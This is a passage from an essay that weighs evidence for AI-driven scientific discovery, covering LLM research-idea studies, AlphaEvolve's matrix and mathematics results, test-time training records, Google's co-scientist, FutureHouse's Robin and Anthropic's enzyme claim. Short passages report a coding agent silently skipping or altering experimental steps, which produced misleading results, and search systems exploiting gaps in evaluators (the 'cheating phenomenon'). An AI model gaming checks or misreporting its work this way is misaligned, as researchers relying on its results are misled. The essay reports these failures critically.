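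Scores for the proposals were also a poor guide to scores for the finished work. The correlation was weak on most measures, and for the model's ideas it was moderately negative on excitement. Funding the most exciting of the 24 would have worked no better than picking at random, and perhaps worse. Carrying out one model idea cost about $2,500 in pay, at the study's rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. That is two and a half times the price assumed for a first test in the pair-counting example above, even though experiments in this field are cheap.

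### Diverging and negating

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked the same question in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They took 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) and invited the scientists who wrote them to judge hypotheses that models had derived from those papers. The idea was that nobody is better placed to assess an answer to a scientific puzzle than someone who has just written a paper about it.

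An LLM extracted the background and central puzzle from each paper, and Bao and colleagues discarded any extract that came too close to the authors' own hypothesis. One puzzle was why borrowers repay more reliably when a group is jointly liable for its members' loans. The authors' hypothesis was that members watch and pressure one another. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone. Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible, and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt.

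Of the 112,101 scientists who received an invitation, 6,749 (about 6%) took part, and 5,259 of those supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Participants resembled non-participants in age, output, citations and earlier work with AI, but strong opinions about AI could still have affected who answered.

"Diverge" in the paper's title means proposing hypotheses unlike everyone else's. Ordinary chat models did this badly. Models from different companies gave similar answers to the same puzzle, so asking several of them adds less variety than one would expect. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, proposed a wider range of hypotheses. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether that range was narrower or wider than the human one, so their title is too strong for reasoning models.

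To negate is to propose a null hypothesis, which states that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. In the lending example, this might be that joint liability makes no difference and groups simply attract more careful borrowers. Scientists seldom propose null hypotheses, and all 26 models, including two that could search the web, proposed them even less often. A likely reason is that researchers tend not to publish failed experiments, so models are trained on far more text about effects that exist than about effects that don't. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors could have known the results before writing the hypotheses.

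Bao and colleagues also looked for signs of this in 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more sharply in medicine, where AI use is more common. They attribute the rise to LLMs, but the timing alone doesn't rule out other causes. Their simulation, in which heavy AI use damages a field's knowledge, doesn't establish the cause either, because it assumes that AI suppresses null results.

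### Which fields liked the ideas

Social scientists gave the models' ideas the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worst in fields where researchers disagree about what they are studying, because there is no consensus to imitate. That may be right, but the scientists rated no human ideas for comparison, so social scientists might just be stricter with all ideas.

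Medical researchers were the most willing to adopt the ideas, about 8% more willing than social scientists. Most of the resistance came from senior scientists, though they did not rate the ideas as less novel or less likely to be true. Among social scientists, willingness was about half a point lower on the nine-point scale for the most cited than for the least cited. In the other fields, the difference was about a tenth of a point.

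In every field, scientists wanted to adopt an idea mainly because they thought it was true. Each extra point for probability went with a rise of 0.31 in willingness to adopt the idea, compared with only 0.12 or 0.13 for novelty or feasibility. This preference for safe ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive. Novelty had impressed the reviewers of prompting ideas far more, perhaps because they were scoring proposals that someone else would have to carry out.

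Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues treat this as a bias, and it may partly be one. But the scientists had already gathered evidence on the puzzle, so they had good reason to think a hypothesis like theirs was more likely to be true.

### A habit of building bridges

None of these ratings show what kind of idea a model tends to have. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied this by reconstructing what the authors of published papers had started from. They used 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and from the journal *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. The method has four steps:

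1. An LLM extracts the paper's main idea and rewrites it as a short proposal, with a motivation and a method.
2. It works backwards to between four and eight earlier papers that probably inspired the idea, using the paper's own account of related work.
3. Nine models see the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposes a new idea.
4. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which is also one of those nine models, sorts all the ideas, human and machine, by the kind of gap they address and the kind of method they use.

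The largest difference was in what Chen and colleagues call bridge opportunities, where a project is motivated by a disconnect between two literatures, methods or bodies of evidence. These made up 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. The models' ideas also relied more often on combining or unifying existing approaches, which was the central method in 22.5% to 38.7% of them and in 5.1% of the human ideas.

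For the two models studied more closely, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of one-sentence summaries of their ideas, compared with 2% for the human papers. People were about ten times as likely as these models to replace one component of an existing method or to separate two things that earlier work had mixed up. These changes are narrower and require knowing which part of a method is causing the problem.

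Some of the difference may come from the task, because asking a model to find gaps across a handful of papers encourages it to connect them. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other wordings, but every version still began with a handful of papers. The human ideas had also passed peer review, and nobody knows how many such connections researchers think of and drop before they write a paper. An LLM assigned the labels, although two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 papers and mostly agreed with it.

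Models proposed bridges more often when they reasoned for longer. With thinking mode on, the small model Qwen3-8B went from proposing bridges 50% of the time to 71%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 52% to 59%. This can be consistent with Bao and colleagues' finding that reasoning models range more widely, because Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues counted types of argument. A model could propose mostly bridges and still connect a greater variety of things.

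### Recombination is not what is missing

Models readily combine existing ideas, in this setting about four or five times as often as the people who wrote the papers. For the overhang argument, this means that a failure to combine ideas doesn't explain why so few discoveries have come from everything models have read. They lack a good way to tell which combinations will work.

However, the earlier papers in this study were all closely related to one human idea, whereas Swanson connected literatures whose authors did not read each other. The study therefore can't show whether a model would find a pair like magnesium and migraine without help. Many of the models' connections may also be less substantial than they sound. Chen and colleagues measured how close each proposal was in meaning to the papers behind it. The human ideas drew more evenly on the whole set than those of the two models they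 examined, despite the language of integration in the models' proposals.

Generating more ideas helps less than one would expect from the overhang argument. Of the 4,000 ideas Si's agent produced on each topic, only about 200 were distinct, even though its prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. The share of ideas that were new kept falling as the agent generated more.

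LLMs couldn't sort the ideas either. In the 2024 study, the best LLM judge separated the top ideas from the bottom ones 53% of the time, barely above chance. Bao and colleagues found that LLM ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, and that the LLM ratings bunched just above the middle of the scale. This is a serious problem for a scheme like Gwern's daydreaming loop, which depends on an LLM critic.

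Training can improve the critic. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on scientists' ratings, and it could then predict which of two biology ideas a scientist would call more novel 69% of the time. Conference reviewers agree about which of two papers is better 61% of the time, although that is a different task. But this critic learned scientists' preferences, which were a poor guide to which ideas worked in the execution study. A better critic would have to learn from experimental results, as Si and colleagues propose.

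### Would the best ideas, or newer models, do better?

Most of this evidence comes from judges rating text rather than testing the ideas. Bao and colleagues tested none of the hypotheses, and a scientist who thinks one improbable may be wrong. Experts who favour ideas close to their own could easily undervalue a surprising one that is true. Of the four studies, only the execution study avoids this problem, and its results lowered the experts' opinion of the model. However, it covered 43 projects in one area of computer science, so the gap could be smaller or larger elsewhere.

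A better objection is that a model can be very useful even if its average idea is terrible, since one excellent idea can make up for 199 poor ones. Si and colleagues concede that their scores describe typical ideas and may miss rare, transformative ones. Their data give the objection some support, as the best-scoring model proposal averaged 7.5 overall and the best human one 6.7. But an excellent idea is useful only if someone can find it among the others. The model ideas in these studies had already been selected from thousands, and their proposal scores did little to predict which would succeed. At $2,500 a test, trying all 200 distinct ideas on one topic would cost $500,000.

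The models are also out of date. The execution result comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of the models that Bao and colleagues used date from 2024 and 2025. Much stronger models exist now, and their ideas may well hold up better when carried out. But the preference for bridges has lasted into 2026. Of the models Chen and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human mix of motivations, but over a third of their ideas would still have had to change type to match it. Claude's proposals were also as specific as the human ones, so vagueness is no longer a reliable sign that a model wrote an idea.

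A model's ability to test its own ideas may matter more than better first ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto tried this in 2024 with an agent that wrote the code for each experiment. The code ran, but the agent often skipped or changed steps in the method it was meant to test or in the older method used for comparison. The results were therefore misleading, and a person had to check them. Such errors do less harm when a program can score the final product directly, regardless of how the model produced it.

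## AlphaEvolve and discoveries that a program can score

Google DeepMind built FunSearch in 2023 and its successor AlphaEvolve in 2025 for problems where an automatic evaluator can score every attempt. Both resemble Gwern's daydreaming loop, but with the evaluator in place of the LLM critic.

### Evolving a program

FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three of them form a line. Three points form a line if, in every dimension, their positions are either all the same or all different. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 3^8 = 6,561 points, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

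FunSearch searches among short Python programs that build sets. An ordinary search would instead start with a random set, change one point at a time and keep the changes that help. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that searching among programs has an advantage because many of the best mathematical objects have a short description in code, while the many mediocre ones that trap an ordinary search often don't.

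AlphaEvolve works in five steps, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a crude but working program, and an evaluator that runs any candidate program and returns a score.
2. Software picks a parent program from a database and puts it in a prompt, along with some other past programs and their scores.
3. An LLM proposes edits to the parent. AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one for quantity and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions.
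4. The evaluator runs the edited program, usually on easy tests first so that hopeless candidates drop out early.
5. The software stores the promising programs and goes back to step 2. It keeps a variety of them, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

FunSearch ran a similar cycle on a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. In most of its mathematical work, it evolves programs that are themselves search methods. Each program has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, so one slow call to an LLM can lead to millions of fast trials.

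A commenter on Demski's question objected that the LLM in FunSearch was only the program-writing component of a larger system. That is fair, but the LLM still matters. AlphaEvolve got worse results when Novikov and colleagues replaced its mix of models with one small model. It also got worse results without the evolutionary cycle, when the model kept editing the same starting program.

### What a score settles

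Anyone can check the cap set without trusting the model. A set of 512 points contains about 22 million groups of three, and a program can test them all in moments. An evaluator like this removes most of the doubt about whether a result is correct.

It does much less for the other three checks. The evaluator can compare a score only with the record a person has given it, which may be out of date. The score doesn't show who supplied the idea, and it measures usefulness only as well as the person who wrote the evaluator defined it. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) defines a discovery as any candidate that scores above the best known one. It treats a larger margin as more significant, but by this definition an improvement in the sixth decimal place is also a discovery.

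### The dispute over 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix is also a 2 by 2 matrix whose entries are 2 by 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues called this the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

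The objection is that people had known methods with 48 or fewer for decades. One, by Shmuel Winograd, dates from 1968 and uses this identity:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₂b₁

Each entry of a 4 by 4 product is a sum of four terms. These form two pairs, and each pair takes one multiplication of the form (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁), so the 16 entries need 32. The extra a₁a₂ terms depend only on the row and the extra b₂b₁ terms only on the column, so each can be computed once and reused. This takes eight more multiplications for each matrix, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) gives a later method of the same type that needs only 46.

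These methods work on numbers but not on blocks. Multiplying out the brackets produces b₂a₂, but the sum needs a₂b₂. The two are equal for numbers but usually not for blocks, which are matrices. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods never swap the order of multiplication, so they can be applied to blocks, then to blocks within those blocks, and so on.

| Method for 4 by 4 matrices | Multiplications | Works on | Can be applied to blocks |
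|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | any numbers | yes |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | any numbers | yes |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | any numbers | no |
| *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* | 46 | any numbers | no |
| AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system | 47 | arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 | yes |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | complex numbers, including real ones | yes |

A fair comparison should combine the older methods, using Strassen's for the blocks and the 46-multiplication method for the individual numbers at the lowest level. For 64 by 64 matrices, this combination needs 49 × 49 × 46 = 110,446 multiplications, slightly fewer than AlphaEvolve's 48³ = 110,592. At 256 by 256, AlphaEvolve's method needs fewer, 5.31 million against 5.41 million, and the gap grows with each further level.

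The claim therefore holds for methods that people can apply recursively, which are the ones that matter for large matrices. Novikov and colleagues mentioned the shorter methods only in a footnote. Their claim to be first is a little less secure, because Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that an earlier paper had announced a similar result.

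Dumas and colleagues also made the method more practical. AlphaEvolve's version uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real, and one complex multiplication requires at least three real ones. Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that keeps the 48 multiplications but replaces the complex numbers with fractions.

Even so, the method has little practical value yet, because additions take time too. In the most efficient version by Dumas and colleagues, the total number of operations for n by n matrices grows as about 7 × n^2.792, compared with about 5 × n^2.807 for the most efficient known variant of Strassen's method. Despite its smaller exponent, on these figures the new method needs fewer operations only when a matrix has billions of rows. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces one 4 by 4 step to 48 multiplications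 and 204 other operations.

### Savings in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's engineering results are less elegant and probably more useful. In one, it sped up a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on an AI chip, which Google uses to train its Gemini models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the tile size. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time. Changing the tile size can't make the kernel's answer wrong. To test whether the rule worked on new matrix shapes, Novikov and colleagues kept half of the shapes out of the search.

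Another rule assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google says this rule recovers idle capacity equal to an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Outsiders can't rerun either test because both depend on Google's own hardware and workloads. But Google put both rules to use, which is better evidence that they are useful than a benchmark score would be.

A third example shows why such results need to be counted carefully. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit design for one of Google's chips, and the designers confirmed that the change was correct. But the software that processes the design at a later stage independently caught the same redundancy.

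### Sixty-seven problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the rest. Many of the matched constructions were probably already the best possible.

In November 2025 Georgiev and colleagues, who include Terence Tao, published a fuller study of 67 problems, some of them already solved. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result on most, improved on it for several and fell short of it on some. They gave no percentages, but they reported every problem they had tried, including those they had tried only briefly, which few others claiming AI discoveries have done.

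One improvement concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Mathematicians study them in grids where arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, and try to find the smallest one. In three dimensions, for certain primes, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, so AlphaEvolve improved only the smallest part of the formula. Two other Google systems then wrote a proof and translated it into Lean.

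In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set was nearly the same as one in an earlier paper. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but it could have been in the model's training data, so we can't tell how much of the construction AlphaEvolve found independently.

Small hints also made a large difference. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a related kind of set in two dimensions, and without help it found only fairly large ones. When they told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, it soon found much smaller sets and eventually reached that size. On an open problem, nobody can be certain that such a hint is correct. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it than when someone else did.

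Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results "already within reach of current mathematics", which people had missed because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so much time. This is a small example of an innovation overhang, and it fits Weitzman's model because each test costs almost nothing. On one problem, they beat the published record with a cheap model for a few dollars in LLM fees.

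### Training a model on one problem

AlphaEvolve's models learn from their attempts only through what they see in the next prompt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to continue training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an LLM that anyone can download, on the single problem they wanted to solve. The training rewards the best attempts rather than a good average, since one excellent solution is enough. Each run consists of 50 rounds of 512 attempts and costs about $500.

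The paper reports results for every problem attempted and new records on almost all of them. Counting circle packing as one problem, there were records on six of nine. METR summarised the paper as advancing the frontier on "every problem we attempted", which is slightly stronger than the paper's claim.

| Problem | Best before | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380876 | yes |
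| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.50287 | yes |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9591 | no |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.635983 | 2.635983 | tied |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip (microseconds, lower) | 1,371 | 1,161 | yes |
| MLA-Decode kernel (microseconds, lower) | 1,654 | 1,669 | no |
| Fishing-net programming contest (higher) | 566,997 | 567,062 | yes |
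| Production-planning contest (higher) | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 | yes |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.71 | yes |

These gains vary greatly in size. The first problem is to find how evenly two halves of a list of numbers can avoid certain overlaps. The true answer lies between 0.379005 and the best upper bound, and the new bound closed about 2.5% of that gap. The improvement in the fishing-net contest was about 0.01%, and the run started from an AI-written program that would already have placed fifth. The TriMul kernel is more impressive. On an older chip, the A100, it took less than half as long as the best human entry, even though it was timed only on the H100 during training.

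Yuksekgonul and colleagues also made 25,600 separate attempts with the same model and no further training. On the overlap problem, this reached 0.380906 and beat AlphaEvolve's record, so that record was probably not very hard to beat. On the H100 kernel, the best result took 5,390 microseconds, about four times as long as the best human entry, so success on that problem depended on learning from failed attempts. METR is puzzled that such cheap successes have not visibly sped up long-run progress on optimisation records.

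### Who chooses the problem and writes the evaluator

People chose all of these problems, and chose ones that suit the method. Most of the open problems that AlphaEvolve made progress on in 2025 came from Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, who also advised on how to present them to the system. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's list and their kernels from past competitions with public leaderboards. Their method needs a score that rises gradually, so it can't yet handle problems where an attempt simply succeeds or fails. Few proofs of open problems come with such a score. We therefore can't generalize from a success rate on problems like these to mathematics as a whole, let alone to science.

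Writing the evaluator is also part of the discovery, because the search can violate any constraint the evaluator doesn't include. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem. But the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, spent many months finding the unstated constraints that a valid solution had to satisfy.

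A search that tests thousands of candidates and favors high scores will find any gap in the scoring rules. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it at only 1,000 points. A program can then score higher with a function that drops below zero between those points, which makes the claimed result false. The remedy is to check the final object again by an exact method. For the matrix result, the evaluator rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number, so that no small numerical error could pass for a solution.

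Other gaps are harder to close because the candidate breaks no rule. The organisers of the TriMul competition confirmed that the winning kernel met their requirements, but noted that it stores some numbers at low precision, which could make it unstable in real use. The new single-cell algorithm has a similar weakness, because it includes steps that directly optimise the benchmark's measure of error. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the algorithm for Yuksekgonul and colleagues, thought the improvement was sensible, but warned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights. Researchers would have to test the algorithm on real biological questions to find out.

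## Biology claims: bacterial gene transfer, a drug for eye disease and an enzyme system

Checking a hypothesis about living cells can take months or years of experiments. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, avoided that wait by asking an AI system a question his group had already answered in work not yet published.

### Borrowed tails

The system was Google's AI co-scientist, which the company announced in February 2025. It consists of six agents that run on Gemini 2.0. According to a feature in Nature, a user describes a goal in a few sentences and can attach relevant papers. The agents search the internet, propose hypotheses, criticise and revise them, and rank them in a tournament. Their final report can be hundreds of pages long.

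Penadés studies stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands). They spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each tail fits only some bacteria. The cf-PICIs make their own heads but no tails, so it was puzzling that they turned up in different bacterial species. After years of experiments, Penadés's group found that the heads can pick up tails from various phages, including phages that infect other species.

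Before making this finding public, the group asked co-scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across species. Within two days it returned five explanations in order of priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, an essay on AI agents and the testing of hypotheses. The first was the one the group had confirmed. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

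But the prompt included a 2023 paper by the group that described how these elements take phage tails to spread, so the system already had the central idea. At the time, the group believed an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also use loose tails outside the cell. Co-scientist may have found the answer because it wasn't restricted by the assumption that had limited the researchers. That would still be useful, but it has little to do with having read the whole literature.

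Penadés said of the result, "Everything was already published, but in different bits" (Fanatical Futurist, *Biotech and enhanced humans*, 2025). Swanson's links also combined published facts, but Swanson had to find the papers himself. Still, the prompt did not make the problem trivial. None of the other AI systems the group tried found the answer, and some missed it even when the group gave them the paper that described it.

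### How much a match is worth

Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that they used a problem they had already solved because confirming an AI's hypothesis can take decades. They could check co-scientist's answer immediately against their own unpublished one. The design is clever, but it makes the result a test of the system rather than a discovery by it. The mechanism is correct and was new to the public, but the group had already found it without co-scientist.

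The match is weaker evidence of insight if a system without much insight could easily have produced it. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a system with real insight would rank the right mechanism first 80% of the time. A system guessing among ten equally plausible mechanisms would do so 10% of the time, so the match would be eight times as likely with insight as with guessing. But a system that has just read an attached paper about stolen tails is likely to rank stolen tails highly. If it would rank them first half the time without any special insight, the match would be only 1.6 times as likely with insight as without it. The true percentages could be more favourable to co-scientist.

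Co-scientist put the right mechanism first on its list, without knowing the answer. A match in fifth place would have meant very little, because five guesses from ten plausible mechanisms would include the right one half the time. The number of laboratories that try such a test also matters. If twenty tried, each with a one in ten chance of a lucky match in first place, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would get such a match, and the others would have little reason to report their results.

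Press coverage mostly compared the two days with the years the group had spent. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* put the group's time at ten years. In CEU UCH's *Professor Jose R Penades tests Google co-scientist system*, Penadés said the hypothesis had taken "seven years of hard work to validate". Co-scientist didn't do any of that validation, so it would have saved the group only the time they spent looking for the idea. They would still have had to do the experiments that confirmed it.

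The other four hypotheses may prove more important. Gottweis and colleagues report that some of the top five opened new lines of research in their laboratories, and Penadés said that his group was working on them. If one of them holds up, it will be a much better example of an AI contribution than the famous one, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it. Penadés had no funding from Google when he praised the system, though he wrote the paper with Google researchers. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* reports that the Imperial team is now helping Google to develop the system.

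### A glaucoma drug for another eye disease

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, tested its system on a question without a known answer. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries.

Ghareeb and colleagues justify the project by applying the overhang hypothesis to medicine. They list existing drugs that doctors could have tried for a second disease much earlier than they did. For example, scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib works by 2010. The same mechanism explains why it can protect hearing, but researchers discovered that effect only ten years later, by screening large numbers of drugs. For ketamine, the delay was 22 years. But the team picked these examples in hindsight from the links that worked, so we can't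 use them to estimate how many equally sensible links would have failed.

Robin uses three agents. Crow writes short summaries of the literature, Falcon writes long reports on individual drugs, and Finch analyses data. People and agents divided the work as follows.

| Stage | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Reviewed 151 papers, ranked ten possible causes of the disease and chose one | Chose the disease |
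| Drugs | Reviewed about 400 papers and ranked 30 candidates | Took the top five |
| Experiment | Outlined a test on cells | Worked out the details and did all the laboratory work |
| Analysis | Wrote and ran the code, often several times on the same data | Supplied the data, named the type of analysis and checked the results |
| Second round | Proposed a follow-up experiment and more drugs | Ran the experiment and tested ten of the drugs |

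The cause Robin chose involves the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye. These cells swallow and digest worn-out pieces of the light-sensitive cells, a process called phagocytosis, but do this less well in people with the disease. Robin proposed looking for drugs that would increase phagocytosis.

Robin's first five candidates included Y-27632, a laboratory chemical that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. It increased phagocytosis. In the second round, Robin proposed ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which is approved in Japan to treat glaucoma. Ripasudil did better than Y-27632 and had the strongest effect of the drugs tested.

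The experiment was modest. Researchers put a drug on the cells for an hour, added tiny beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, waited three hours and measured how much the cells glowed. They used beads because they had them available, although Robin had suggested using pieces of real light-sensitive cells. The experiment showed that ripasudil makes cultured cells swallow more beads, but it provides little evidence about whether the drug slows the loss of sight in people. Ghareeb and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract that Robin identified "a novel treatment" and that it discovered and validated a therapeutic candidate. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns about this type of overstatement in systems like co-scientist, where people may mistake a hypothesis good enough to test for a broader discovery.

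Even the size of the effect is uncertain. Finch's analysis showed that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, or by 650%. A human analysis of the experiment also showed an increase, but it was 1.75-fold, or 75%. Ghareeb and colleagues mention this smaller figure only in brackets.

Ghareeb and colleagues note that human scientists also differ in which cells they count, and that this can affect their conclusions. In a made-up example, counting only very bright cells might include 1% of the untreated cells and 7.5% of the treated ones, a 7.5-fold increase. Counting dimmer cells too might raise those shares to 40% and 70%, a 1.75-fold increase from the same cells. Robin runs Finch up to ten times and looks for a consensus, because Finch's answers can vary between runs on identical data. That removes random variation, but it doesn't help if most runs make the same questionable choice.

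### Both halves in one paper

Robin looks like a good test of recombination. The disease involves poor phagocytosis and ROCK inhibitors improve phagocytosis, so ROCK inhibitors might treat the disease. This has the same form as Swanson's argument about fish oil.

Scientists had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for diseases in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the eye, including the wet form of macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues make the narrow claim that Robin was the first to propose using them to treat the dry form through their effect on phagocytosis.

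Ghareeb and colleagues also looked into where Robin got the idea, which developers of such systems rarely do. Robin had retrieved a paper showing that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in weak retinal cells from human donors. Ghareeb and colleagues cite the same paper as one of three sources for the link between poor phagocytosis and ageing or macular degeneration. Both halves of the argument were therefore in one paper, and a specialist who read it could have thought of using Y-27632. The second step, from Y-27632 to ripasudil, replaced a laboratory chemical with an approved eye drug of the same class.

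The idea could still be good. If nobody had acted on the paper, a system that reads hundreds of papers per disease and picks out neglected suggestions would be useful. But the idea added little to what one group had already published, and it supports only the weakest version of the overhang hypothesis.

The test also can't show whether Robin ranked the drugs well. People tested only the top five in the first round, so nobody knows whether five from the bottom of the list would have done worse. This matters because LLM judges ranked ideas poorly in the studies by Si and by Bao. Robin has also produced hypotheses for ten other diseases. Ghareeb and colleagues present these as a sign of how widely it applies, but without experiments to show how many are right.

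### Repeats beside an enzyme

Anthropic's claim of September 2026 began with data instead of a disease. The company had set up its own biology laboratory that spring. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's model had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to find interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists use these enzymes in many laboratory tools, and databases contain vast numbers that nobody has studied. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, starting from 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. They collected more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 systems and narrowed these down to 20.

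One agent looked at the DNA next to one of the enzymes and noticed a sequence that repeated at regular intervals. Scientists also first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial defence system they later adapted to edit genes, as an odd set of repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. ART occurs in very large phages and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene of unknown function and an array of units about 200 DNA letters long.

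They argue that this kind of search needs something like a human's ability to notice oddities. An ordinary program sorts sequences by features that someone chose in advance, so it misses any oddity nobody thought to include, and experts can't look at billions of sequences. If LLMs can notice oddities at that scale, their capacity to examine so much data matters as much as their knowledge. This differs from the overhang argument because the agents were examining raw data that perhaps no person had ever looked at, rather than combining published findings.

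The evidence for ART's repeats is strong, because anyone can check them in the DNA, but there is less evidence for what the system does. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, Anthropic's researchers then examined data from a 2022 experiment in which other scientists had recorded the RNA that a phage called SA1 makes during infection. They found many small RNA molecules from the repeated region. When they put the region into the common lab bacterium *E. coli*, it produced small RNAs there too. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs or that the system edits anything.

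Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Those experiments did not show gene editing. In remarks that Anthropic released, Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study. Another biologist was more critical, arguing in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

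How much the model contributed is also in dispute. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, told CNN that it was "a real shift" for a system to receive a broad direction and then judge for itself what was interesting. In the same report, which Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. The lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The agent noticed the repeats after these researchers had chosen a type of enzyme that was likely to have interesting neighbours.

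### The researcher in Copenhagen

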